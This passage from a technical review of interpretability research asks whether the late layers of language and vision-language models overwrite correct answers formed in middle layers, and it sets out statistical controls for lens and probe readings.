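*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on lists of 3 to 15 different items. The seven models in its main comparison, which had 14 to 72 billion parameters, made different kinds of errors. Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. On one list of eleven, after the first digit "1", it gave "2" a probability of 88.5% and the correct second digit "1" only 11.1%. Llama-3.1-70B usually gave numbers that were too low.

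The number of tokens in a list doesn't alone explain why models miscount, although it is a common explanation. Ait Hou and colleagues tested it using random strings, which take about four times as many tokens as common words. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately.

When a model gave a wrong answer, a probe on its final-layer state still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, the probe reached only about 7%. Longer lists also made longer prompts, as in Venkatesh's experiment. A probe trained on lists of up to ten items predicted roughly ten for all longer lists, so it did not measure quantity in general.

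The researchers also trained probes to predict the answer the model would actually give. When the model was wrong, these probes predicted its answer only 40 to 76% of the time, even though the output step computes that answer from the same state. How easily a probe can read a number is therefore weak evidence of whether the output step uses it.

Ait Hou and colleagues found signs of an override in Qwen2.5-32B. On lists of eleven items, the lens showed the correct digit gaining probability in the middle of the network and losing it late. They traced most of the change to an MLP and tried to reverse it by multiplying that MLP's output by −0.5. This corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. They had targeted wrong answers on lists of odd length, and the method corrected about 20% of these in Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, although both models tend to replace odd counts with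 even ones. Similar errors can thus have different causes in different models.

When Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B had to write out the list items before giving the total, they answered at least 98% of the lists correctly. The models can evidently count, but they often fail when they have to give the total immediately.

### Extra legs in edited pictures

Vision-language models convert a picture into a series of vectors, which the transformer processes together with the words of the question. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied what happens when a picture contradicts what the model has learned to expect. They used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three, and asked how many legs the animal has. Other pairs showed altered flags, logos and game boards.

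Across 197 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the original pictures but for only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

The researchers trained a probe at each layer to read a count from 1 to 9 at the last position of the prompt. They trained the probes on photographs from another collection that the model had counted correctly. They then looked at the edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar count. In 49.8% of these cases, the true count had a probability above 50% at some middle layer where the probe was generally reliable, but later layers favoured the familiar count. The figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

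The probes were trained on ordinary photographs, so they could not have memorised the edited pictures. But the figures include an error if any one of several layers meets the condition, and Zhou and colleagues give no comparison with a third number, such as four legs, that neither the picture nor habit supports. The late switch is also ambiguous, because the true count and the model's answer always matched in the training photographs. A late probe may therefore have learned to read the answer the model is about to give, and could show "two" even if the layer still held the information about the third leg.

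To see whether the middle layers' information affected the answer, the researchers compared the two pictures of each pair. Let s be the probe's logit for the edited picture's count minus its logit for the familiar count, and let t be the same difference in the model's own output. The edit changes these values by:

u = s(edited) − s(original)

M = t(edited) − t(original)

If the output depends on what the probe reads, pairs with a larger u should also have a larger M. Zhou and colleagues estimated this for each layer with the equation

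M = a + β · u + error

where they measured u in standard deviations and used a separate constant a for each topic. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3-billion-parameter model, β was only 0.12. In layers 24 to 35, the last twelve, it was 0.88. A pair in which the middle layers registered the edit strongly was therefore hardly more likely to show a large change in the output. Near the end, a strong relation is to be expected, because the final state determines the answer. The more informative finding is that the relation appears so late. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-7B showed a similar pattern, with a lasting relation starting at 59% and 77% of their depth.

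This is a correlation, so the researchers also swapped states in the 3-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on the original picture, replaced the state at the last position with the one from the edited picture, and measured how far t moved towards the edited count. Swaps in the early and middle layers had little effect. The shift was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer. A swap after the last layer replaces the whole output, so 0.301 is the average effect of the edit. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about 1.35, which is too little to change most answers.

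The jump at layer 27 comes from attention. When the researchers swapped the state just before this layer's attention step, t moved by 0.067, and when they swapped it just after, t moved by 0.227. A state swapped in before the step still attends to the original picture, while one swapped in afterwards already includes what attention collected from the edited picture, so the difference between the two shifts is the attention step's contribution. The MLP that follows made almost no difference.

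This contribution favours the true count, so layer 27 adds visual evidence for the right answer rather than suppressing it, but not enough to outweigh the familiar count. The results show that a probe can often extract the true count from the middle layers, but the state there has little influence on the answer. One reservation is that after an early swap, later layers attend to the original picture again and may undo the change.

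Another experiment suggests that the failure extends beyond the last few layers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such pairs, which raised its accuracy on the subset of examples they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced some of the original model's layers with the retrained ones. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%. When they replaced layers at the end of the model, replacing the final 14 to 20 of the 36 helped most.

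Vision-language models also rely on expectation in ordinary tests. The researchers blurred the pictures in twelve standard benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, 29 to 48% of answers stayed the same throughout. These answers were correct at least as often as the model's answers to sharp pictures overall. Models can therefore answer many questions correctly without using the details that the blur removed.

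### Expected words and visible evidence

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (September 2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues examine the same conflict without reading any layers. They asked five vision-language models to fill a gap in a caption. In their main example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach," and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model may answer "volleyball" because the word fits the text so well.

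The researchers also tested separately whether each model recognised the evidence. They asked whether the picture shows soccer, whether the women are playing it and the men volleyball, and whether the reverse is true. To measure how strongly the text alone favours a wrong word, they used the score

prior = P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(correct word))

where both probabilities come from the model without the picture. If the text alone gives "volleyball" 60% and "soccer" 0.5%, the score is 0.99.

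When a model had answered all the evidence questions correctly, it usually filled the gap correctly too. Accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 98.3% across models when the prior scored below 0.99, and from 89.9% to 95.6% when it scored higher. All five models were less accurate with the stronger prior, by 1.8 to 7.8 points. The largest difference comes from 1 error in 43 cases with the weaker prior and 10 in 99 with the stronger one, so it could be partly due to chance.

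Most of the errors caused by expectation seem to arise earlier. Gemma 3 4B rejected the misleading descriptions in 60% of cases when it used the picture to correct the word it had guessed from the text, but in only 16% when it kept the wrong word. So in many of the biased cases, the model had not fully worked out who was doing what.

Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing their meaning. For example, replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her" could change the word a model chose. They selected these examples to show that such changes occur, not to measure how often. The evidence questions require separate runs of the model, so a correct answer to them does not show that the right word ranked first at any middle layer in the run that produced the wrong word. Fang and colleagues add that the bias is harder to observe in stronger models,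 which more often use the picture to correct a misleading expectation.

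## Was the right answer really there, or was it a misreading or a lucky guess?

An apparent override can mislead in four ways. The right answer may have ranked first at some layer by luck. The lens may favour one word whatever the input. A probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. A layer may hold the answer in a form that the rest of the network never uses. Researchers can check for each problem, but few studies have checked for all four.

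### More layers, more lucky hits

Suppose each of a chess network's 15 layers picked one of 30 legal moves at random. The probability that at least one of them picked the winning move would be

1 − (29/30)^15 = 40%

although each layer alone would be right only 3% of the time. With fewer options the effect is larger. For a question with five possible answers and eight layers that guess independently, any-layer accuracy is

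1 − (4/5)^8 = 83%

Suppose a network guesses at random among five options, independently at each of its eight layers. The last layer would be right on 20% of questions. On another 63%, at least one earlier layer would be right but the last would be wrong, so the network would seem to override most of its correct answers even though it was only guessing.

Each layer starts from the state that the previous layer left, so neighbouring layers usually give the same answer instead of independent guesses. If all eight always gave the same answer, any-layer accuracy would be 20%. The true chance rate normally lies between that and the rate for independent guesses, and researchers have to measure it.

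The chance of a lucky guess also depends on how many answers the network is choosing among. The image classifier that Kaya and colleagues studied had 200 categories, and seven random picks (six internal classifiers and the final layer) would include the right one only 3% of the time. But if the network had narrowed a photograph down to five similar categories, including the right one, and the seven picks were random among those, the chance would be 79%.

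One way to measure the chance rate is to follow a wrong answer. For each question that the network gets wrong, the researcher picks another wrong answer that is about as plausible as the right one, and counts how often it takes the lead at a middle layer and loses it again:

excess = share of right answers that lead and then lose − share of comparable wrong answers that do the same

If the right answer appears in the middle layers and then disappears on 20% of the questions, and a comparable wrong answer does so on 15%, only about 5 percentage points need an explanation. In chess, the comparable wrong answer would be another check or capture, so the comparison would also address whether middle layers simply favour attacking moves.

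Venkatesh took readings from Llama-3.2-3B while it counted ten repeated words. Among the numbers, the right one, 10, took the lead in layer 24 and lost it to 14 in layer 26. But 17, 1, 4 and 8 also led at some point and lost the lead. Most of these changes mean little, because until layer 22 the top token in the whole vocabulary was not a number. Even after that, 8 briefly led in layer 24, just before 10 did. The right answer led for longer, but one prompt isn't enough to tell whether that was more than chance.

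Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing a single fixed layer with the last one. Halawi and colleagues found that, with false labels in the prompt, layer 19 of Llama-2-7B beat the full model on all 14 datasets. If that layer were no better than the last one and the datasets were independent, this would happen once in 16,384 (2^14) times. Even if the researchers had chosen the best of 31 layers after seeing the scores, the probability would be at most 0.2%, so luck is a poor explanation. However, this comparison shows only the net effect, not how many individual answers changed in each direction.

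Sandmann and colleagues counted a chess puzzle as forgotten if any middle layer had solved it, so some of their cases could be lucky guesses. Their best answer to this objection is the look-ahead experiment. When they cut the look-ahead connections, the winning move lost its lead almost four times as often as when they cut other connections.

### When the lens favours a word

The lens can misread a middle layer that stores information in another form than the output step expects, and the errors can be systematic. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of every token over a large sample of text, once for the model's final output (p) and once for the lens at layer l (q_l). They then measured how far the two averages differ:

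bias = Σ_v p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q_l(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v, and a lens without bias scores 0. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A score of 4 bits means that the lens gives a typical token from the final output only one-sixteenth of the probability it should. For comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half of the layers was often just the last token the model had read.

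A bias can look like an override when researchers score only one kind of item. Suppose a middle-layer lens ranks "dog" above "cat" for every input. It will score 100% on descriptions of dogs and 0% on descriptions of cats. If researchers test only the dog descriptions and the bias disappears in later layers, the network will seem to lose a correct answer that it had never computed.

Liu's label-fixation study is open to this objection because it scored only descriptions of dogs. Liu argues that comparing prompts with balanced and identical labels controls for bias, since both readings use the same lens and target word. The comparison shows that the labels changed the later readings, but it doesn't show that layers 9 to 11 had recognised a dog.

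Liu also reversed the test by labelling every example "dog" and asking about cats. Accuracy was 0% in three models and 10% in a fourth. This rules out the possibility that the models failed merely because they were biased against answering "dog". However, the check covered only the final answers. To establish whether the middle layers really told the animals apart, someone would have to read layers 9 to 11 on descriptions of cats and see whether "cat" is the leading answer there.

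Two designs remove a fixed preference. One is the median adjustment that Halawi and colleagues used. On a task with two labels, a lens that adds the same amount to the score of "Positive" for every review raises the median as well, so each review stays on the same side of it. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) instead uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite right answers. Let s be the true signal for "yes" over "no", and b the fixed preference of the lens:

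reading when "yes" is right = b + s

reading when "no" is right = b − s

Half the difference between the two readings is s, because b cancels out. Using this design, the study found that the middle layers of 17 models often temporarily favored the wrong answer before late layers corrected it. Neither method removes a preference that changes with the input, such as one that is stronger after certain kinds of prompts.

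A lead also means little while the probabilities of all the candidate answers are close to zero. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities of answers at every layer of ten models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both started low and began to rise sharply at the same layer. Before that layer, whichever answer ranks higher is still almost as unlikely as the other.

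### What the tuned lens can hide

The tuned lens greatly reduces the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, but it creates another problem. It is trained to match the final output, so it learns to predict what the later layers usually do.

Suppose a pattern in the layer-20 state reads as answer A through the plain lens, and the later layers nearly always turn it into B. During training, the tuned lens's correction scores better if it translates the pattern as B, so the finished lens shows B at layer 20 and hides the override. The more regular an override is, the easier it is for the lens to learn. A prior in the late layers would produce regular overrides, so the tuned lens is most likely to miss the ones that matter here. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern, reporting that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps of a computation more aggressively than the plain lens does.

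So if a tuned lens shows no override, that is only weak evidence that none occurred. An override that does show up is better evidence, because training the lens tends to hide overrides. Belrose and colleagues found such cases when they repeated the experiment with false labels. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, three models reached accuracies of 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance at the last. The lens was trained on ordinary text, where prompts full of false labels are rare, so it had little chance to learn what late layers do with them.

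The two lenses can also give very different readings of the same states. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top readings of early layers were mostly very common words under the tuned lens, but mostly tokens outside the thousand most common under the plain lens. The paper suggests that the plain lens may be unable to decode those layers, since a token picked at random would also usually be one of the tens of thousands of rarer ones. An apparent override is less likely to be an artifact of the lens if it appears under both.

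### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it can succeed by learning the task rather than by reading an answer that the network has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Their main example is labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The network cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

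selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one more layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is very weak evidence of what ELMo had computed.

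The control task can also change how layers compare, which matters for any claim that information fades with depth. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Probes may have scored well on the first layer because they could more easily tell which word was present.

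*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because real labels depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb), while a control task gives each word one fixed label, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control task would have ranked one probe as the least selective, although another test had shown the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a network's states can't help with random labels. A state that records which word is present makes those labels easier to memorise.

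A second baseline is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy still mixes information from its input but has learned nothing, so whatever the probe achieves there comes from the input and the probe. The look-ahead probes for chess do clearly better on the trained network than on a random copy.

The probes for counting have been checked less rigorously. Datta and colleagues decided against control tasks because they tested their probes on words that had not appeared in training, so memorising whole words could not help. That argument is sound, but long words consist of several tokens, and the same token can occur in different words. A linear probe could therefore learn how many Rs each token contains and compute the total itself, even if the model doesn't. Their probes for single tokens scored above 90% in the early layers on tokens they had never seen,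 so the models do seem to encode the letters within a token. It is less certain that the models also add up the letters across tokens.

Venkatesh compared the layers with the initial embedding, where the probe's R² was −0.17. This baseline was bound to fail because the probe read the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every list, and that token's state contains nothing about the list before the first attention step. A probe with no information can only predict the average of the other 12 prompts, which gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17. After the first layer, attention has brought in information from the whole prompt, including its length, so the jump to 0.99 doesn't show that the model counted.

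The prompts Garcia used remove that shortcut, but the probes still had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0 and reached at most 0.997 in later layers. On the easy examples, R² rose more, from 0.664 at layer 0 to 0.949 at layer 3, which suggests that the first few layers do contribute something.

A high R² also doesn't guarantee an exact count. The typical error of a probe is

typical error = standard deviation of the counts × √(1 − R²)

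For counts spread evenly from 1 to 30, a probe with an R² of 0.99 has a typical error of 0.87. Identifying the right whole number reliably requires an error below 0.5. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports probes with R² values between 0.94 and 0.999 but typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items, which grew with depth. If a network's middle layers encode only an approximate count, such as "about eleven", later layers have no exact answer to overwrite.

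The most useful control depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 original probes beat the versions trained on shuffled labels, so they had picked up more than position. A counting study could likewise shuffle the counts among prompts of equal length.

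*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained two sets of probes on models that count objects in pictures, one for the true count and one for the count the model would give. The probes for the true count stopped improving at fairly early layers, while those for the model's answer were best near the end. This suggests that information about the true count is available well before the model settles on an answer, but it doesn't show that the right number was ever the model's leading answer.

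### From readable to used

The output step may be unable to use a count that a linear probe recovers, even though both are linear, because their weights differ. The probe's weights are fitted only to counting, whereas the output step uses the same weights for every text the model produces, and those weights may ignore the direction that the probe found. *RepProbe*, the study of repeated actions in videos, doesn't account for this difference when it argues that any count the probe recovers is also available to the output step because the probe has no more capacity.

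To test whether a network uses an answer, researchers have to change its internal state and see how the reply changes. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), four language models answered short factual questions. In the later part of each network, the states for all questions with the same answer lay close to a common average. When the researchers moved a state to the average for another answer, the model's reply changed. In the first half to two-thirds of the layers, such moves almost never produced the right answer, so a right answer that a probe finds there has little influence on the reply. In near misses, the right answer was in second place when an answer first formed, so it had not led and then been overwritten.

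Patching from a successful run into a failing one, as in the experiments on label fixation, may simply import the right answer. A better test uses a middle-layer state from the failing run itself. *Wrong Before Right* does something similar by transplanting middle-layer states into another run of the model to see which answer they produce. The same method could test a suspected override. If the transplanted state led to the right answer, the failing run must have contained that answer in usable form.

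Ablation also works within the failing run, but it can damage the state. Suppose a late MLP adds between 9 and 11 to some direction on every input. Setting its output to zero removes about 10, most of which is unrelated to the particular question. Mean ablation, which substitutes the average output (here 10), does less damage. Belrose and colleagues also use resampling ablation, which substitutes values from another input chosen at random.

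Gentler methods such as mean ablation can miss the effect researchers are looking for. If the MLP pushes every answer towards "1", that constant push is part of its average output, so mean ablation leaves it in place. Zeroing the MLP's output removes the push, but any change in the answers may come from damage to the model instead. It helps to run both, and to repeat them on random components of the same size.

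The logit lens amounts to setting all later layers to zero, so it has the same weakness as zeroing. When Halawi and colleagues removed the layers after layer 16 of GPT-J, they repeated the lens reading at that layer, so the agreement between the two results is not independent evidence. Removing only the attention heads is a separate test.

Disabling a component can also change a wrong answer without recovering the right one. When Venkatesh disabled an MLP in Llama-3.2-1B, some wrong counts changed to other wrong counts. In those cases, the MLP affected the output but had not been suppressing the right count.

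### A standard of evidence

A convincing case for an override should meet four conditions:

1. The right answer leads at a middle layer and loses its lead more often than a comparable wrong answer does, or a layer chosen in advance beats the last one.
2. The reading separates right from wrong answers in both directions, so that a fixed preference for one word can't explain it.
3. If the evidence comes from a probe, the probe beats an untrained network or a control for the obvious shortcuts.
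4. An intervention in the failing run brings back the right answer, does so more often than a random intervention, and doesn't harm a similar number of correct answers.

The table applies these conditions to five of the studies.

| Study | Better than chance | Fair reading | Probe controls | Right answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, false labels | Yes, on average accuracy | Yes | No probe used | Partly |
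| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Partly, through look-ahead | Partly, since attacking moves may have an advantage | Yes | Partly, since steering also solves puzzles that no layer had solved |
| Liu, identical labels | Not shown | No, dogs only | No probe used | Only with states from another run |
| Datta and colleagues, letters | Not shown | Not shown | Partly, through unseen words | Not tested |
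| Venkatesh, repeated words | Not shown | Not shown | No, length not controlled | For a few list lengths in one model |

The two strongest studies support different claims. Halawi and colleagues show that a middle layer can be more accurate than the last one across many datasets, but their averages don't show which correct answers the model had and then lost. Sandmann and colleagues identify individual cases, the forgotten puzzles in which the winning move lost its late lead when they cut the look-ahead connections.

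## Do late layers spoil more answers than they repair?

Overrides lower a network's accuracy only if they outnumber late rescues. For any layer l,

final accuracy = accuracy at layer l + late rescues − overrides

where each term is a share of the same set of questions. Kaya and colleagues published all four numbers for an image classifier, and Sandmann and colleagues published enough to work them out for their chess puzzles.

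| Network | Earlier reading | Accuracy there | Late rescues | Overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | First internal classifier | 24% | 38% | 3% | 59% |
| Chess network | Second-to-last layer | 68% | 17% | 12% | 73% |

In both networks, the later layers repaired more answers than they spoiled, but the margin was much smaller in chess. The chess figures leave out puzzles that no layer solved.

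Most studies report only the accuracy at each layer. With A_l for the accuracy at layer l and A_L for the final accuracy, this sets limits on the share of overrides:

max(0, A_l − A_L) ≤ overrides ≤ min(A_l, 1 − A_L)

If accuracy rises from 60% at an intermediate layer to 70% at the final layer, the later layers could have spoiled correct answers on anywhere from 0 to 30% of the questions and repaired wrong answers on 10 to 40%.

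### Net gains on ordinary questions

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) measured such net changes on four-option multiple-choice questions. It applied the logit lens to the answer letters to find the "hard decision layer", where the model's final choice made its largest jump in the ranking. Accuracy before this layer was mostly close to chance. The table shows percent accuracy from the decision layer to the output, on 100 questions for each combination of model and dataset.

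| Model | QASC | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70 → 72 | 58 → 61 | 87 → 86 | 40 → 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 → 74 | 45 → 59 | 63 → 80 | 41 → 32 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 51 → 67 | 45 → 47 | 56 → 72 | 36 → 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 → 62 | 46 → 49 | 68 → 76 | 33 → 37 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 combinations, and by 6 points on average across all of them. It is unclear whether the first figure in each pair is the accuracy at the decision layer or an average from that layer on.

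The only large loss is Llama's on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. By the limits above, between 9 and 41 of the 100 answers were overrides. The loss would be very unlikely to arise by chance if there were 9 overrides and no rescues, but it easily could if there were 41 overrides and 32 rescues. After further training on similar questions, the same model gained 9 points in its late layers.

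The option labels also mattered. On QASC, Qwen's late layers added 2 points when the options were labeled with letters and 20 points when they were labeled with Roman numerals.

Later layers matter much more when the model generates free text. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a 24-layer model that took every token from layer 12. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error with 1 as the best possible value, was 178, compared with 1.70 for the full model. The text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens. Part of this damage accumulates because the model predicts each new token from text that includes its earlier bad tokens.

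### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

Jiaqi Deng's *Wrong Before Right* is the most detailed study of late rescues. Deng tested 17 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ only in a word or phrase, such as a negation. At each layer, Deng calculated the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other for both prompts, then took the difference between the two results. The sign of this difference at the last layer gives the model's decision. The "wrong-dip" is the furthest the difference gets from zero with the opposite sign between 25% and 90% of the network's depth.

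The dip measures disagreement with the model's own output, so it would also appear if later layers overrode a correct answer with a wrong one. But the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so nearly all dips were cases where later layers corrected a wrong answer, and overrides could make up at most 3% of the pairs. This test can therefore reveal many rescues but hardly any overrides, and it can't show how the two compare on harder tasks.

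The plain logit lens exaggerated the dip in Llama, giving 0.72 where a causal test gave 0.023. Deng therefore compared models using the causal test, which transplants middle-layer states into a neutral prompt. The table shows how training a base model to follow instructions changed the dip.

| Model | Change in the dip |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | +0.007 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +0.013 |
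| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +0.138 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +0.169 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +0.182 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 |

This training clearly deepened the dip in the larger Qwen2.5 models, although their final answers were about as accurate as before. The changes in the two smallest models and in Qwen3 were within the margin of error. The decrease in Llama was statistically significant on its own, but with nine comparisons, there is about a one in six chance of getting at least one result that strong by chance alone.

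To test whether correct answers depended on late layers, Deng damaged those layers. One method, compression, replaced the weights of the late MLPs with a simpler approximation. With the late layers compressed, answers with large dips were three to seven times more likely to flip than answers with small dips in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Compressing the middle layers or rounding all weights to 8 bits did not produce this pattern. However, removing half of the units in the middle layers' MLPs also affected answers with large dips the most in two larger models, and the idea of a late rescue alone does not explain that result.

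Deng also set the contributions of the last 15% of layers to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. Among the third of items with the largest dips, 11% flipped, compared with none in the third with the smallest dips. On pairs that test who did what to whom, these rates were 29.3% and 3.4%.

So the final layers correct some answers, but earlier layers do most of the correcting. The last mismatch between the lens reading and the output came latest in the 32-billion-parameter models, and even there it typically came 55 to 59% of the way through the layers.

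The detour is also unnecessary. When Deng fine-tuned models with a penalty on wrong readings in the middle layers, the dip shrank by 67 to 70% in two Qwen models, while accuracy on new examples was practically the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Answers that form late

In some tasks, the middle layers haven't computed a correct answer that later layers could overwrite. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tracked sums such as "306 + 136 =" through GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model from 2022. When the numbers were large, the correct result began gaining probability around layers 35 to 40 and ranked first only after the last layer. Until then, the top token usually wasn't a number. When all numbers were below 100, the result appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first around layers 32 to 34.

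For the larger sums, accuracy at layer 43 is close to zero, so nearly all the correct final answers emerge in later layers. However, the lens ranked the whole vocabulary, and ranking only numbers might show the result somewhat earlier.

The readings also suggest how the model assembles the result. Right after attention steps, the lens often showed parts of the question. Each of the two numbers ranked first at some layer in 45 to 49% of the sums, and the plus sign had a 99% probability at layer 37, around where the result emerged. With three numbers to add or subtract, the model was right at most 12% of the time. In 62% of these problems, at most one of the three numbers ever ranked first. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that too little of the question had reached the last position. If so, the model never computed the right answer.

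Late layers can also write right and wrong answers in the same way. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but makes no other mistakes. They replayed such solutions in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and measured the written sign's lead over the other sign at each layer. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, and only 26 of 703 errors formed early. For correct signs, the lead usually peaked in the last quarter too, and the same layers wrote them.

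In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus sign whatever the right answer is. Layer 77 opposes them most strongly when the model goes on to write a plus, and errors occur when this opposition is missing. The harmful and helpful contributions all fall within four layers, so comparing the middle of the network with its output shows only their sum.

### Errors that form early

Other errors arise long before the late layers. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts sound, the same questions twice, once with a recording and once with only the model's own written description of it. On 73 clips, the model answered correctly from the recording but wrongly from the description. For one clip of a roar, it answered "lion" from the recording and "wolf" from the description.

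In the runs with the description, the wrong answer took over at a median of 12% of the network's depth, about where the sound begins to make right answers readable in the runs with a recording. Only about 15% of the wrong answers formed at the output layer.

Late layers did not cause most of these errors, but the comparison is weak evidence of how often they cause errors in general. The descriptions often left out the decisive detail, so the model may have been unable to find the right answer. Fan and colleagues also caution that lens readings are noisy in early layers.

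For factual questions, *The Shape of Wisdom* measured how often a layer's state already pointed to the model's final answer, right or wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. In the three other models, the jump came 62–71% of the way through the layers.

In near misses, where the model picked the right option when given the question as multiple choice, the right answer's median rank at the layer of the jump was 1 or 2, depending on the model. Where it ranked first, later layers may have overridden it, but the study doesn't report how often this happened.

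### When the obvious answer should lose

Some instructions require a model to suppress the answer it would normally give. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that call for a single obvious word, with an instruction not to use that word. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". It avoided the word in 1,876 cases and used it in 624.

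Rana then compared successes and failures on prompts where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 80% without the ban. In the lens readings, the word's probability was close to zero until layer 21 (layers are numbered 0 to 27). With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 in the successes and then fell to 22%, while in the failures it kept rising to 86%. Without the ban, both groups ended at 93 to 94%.

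In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the MLP raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. The model therefore avoids this obvious word when late layers suppress it strongly enough, and part of the difference is that the MLP raises its logit less in successes.

Activation patching supports this. In a sample of successes, Rana replaced the state after layer 26 with the one from the run without the ban, and the forbidden word's probability rose by 24 percentage points on average. Replacing states up to layer 17 had almost no effect. In 27% of the failures, the ban made the forbidden word more probable than it had been without any instruction.

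A researcher who scored "Paris" as the right answer would count many of the successes as overrides. The same would happen if they scored the ordinary sum as right on the prompts Ye and colleagues used, which contain examples such as "1+1=3". In Gemma-2 9B, the sharp shift from the ordinary sum toward the answer that fits the examples comes only after layer 38 of 42.

### Where the balance turns negative

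In language models, the best evidence that late layers do more harm than good comes from prompts with false examples, where accuracy falls after a certain layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping early also beat the full model on most of its datasets when the prompt contained harmful context. With helpful context, stopping early reduced performance only slightly at some settings. The prompts with identical labels that Liu used may be another case, but the lens readings covered only descriptions of dogs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

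Much of the evidence on vision-language models consists of selected errors. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) gives an example in which a picture shows a yellow banana and the accompanying text falsely describes it as brown. "Yellow" ranks first by layers 19 to 21, and then "brown" overtakes it. Late layers override the correct answer here, but a single case can't show how often they correct a misreading of a picture.

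*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) covers 200 questions in which the right option was shorter than the wrong ones. The model got 72% of them wrong. In these cases, the right option fell to a probability of 10% in the late layers, while the wrong ones rose to an average of 31% each. All options had started near 25%, so on average the right one had no clear lead before it fell.

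*FADE* (2026) directly compares cases that the model got right with cases that it got wrong, though it covers only 50 in total. The MLPs in layers 16 to 22, which the paper attributes the errors to, raised the right answer's score by an average of 8.4 in the 40 cases that the model got right and lowered it by an average of 3.5 in the 10 that it got wrong. Across all 50 cases, they raised it by an average of 6.0, so they helped far more than they hurt.

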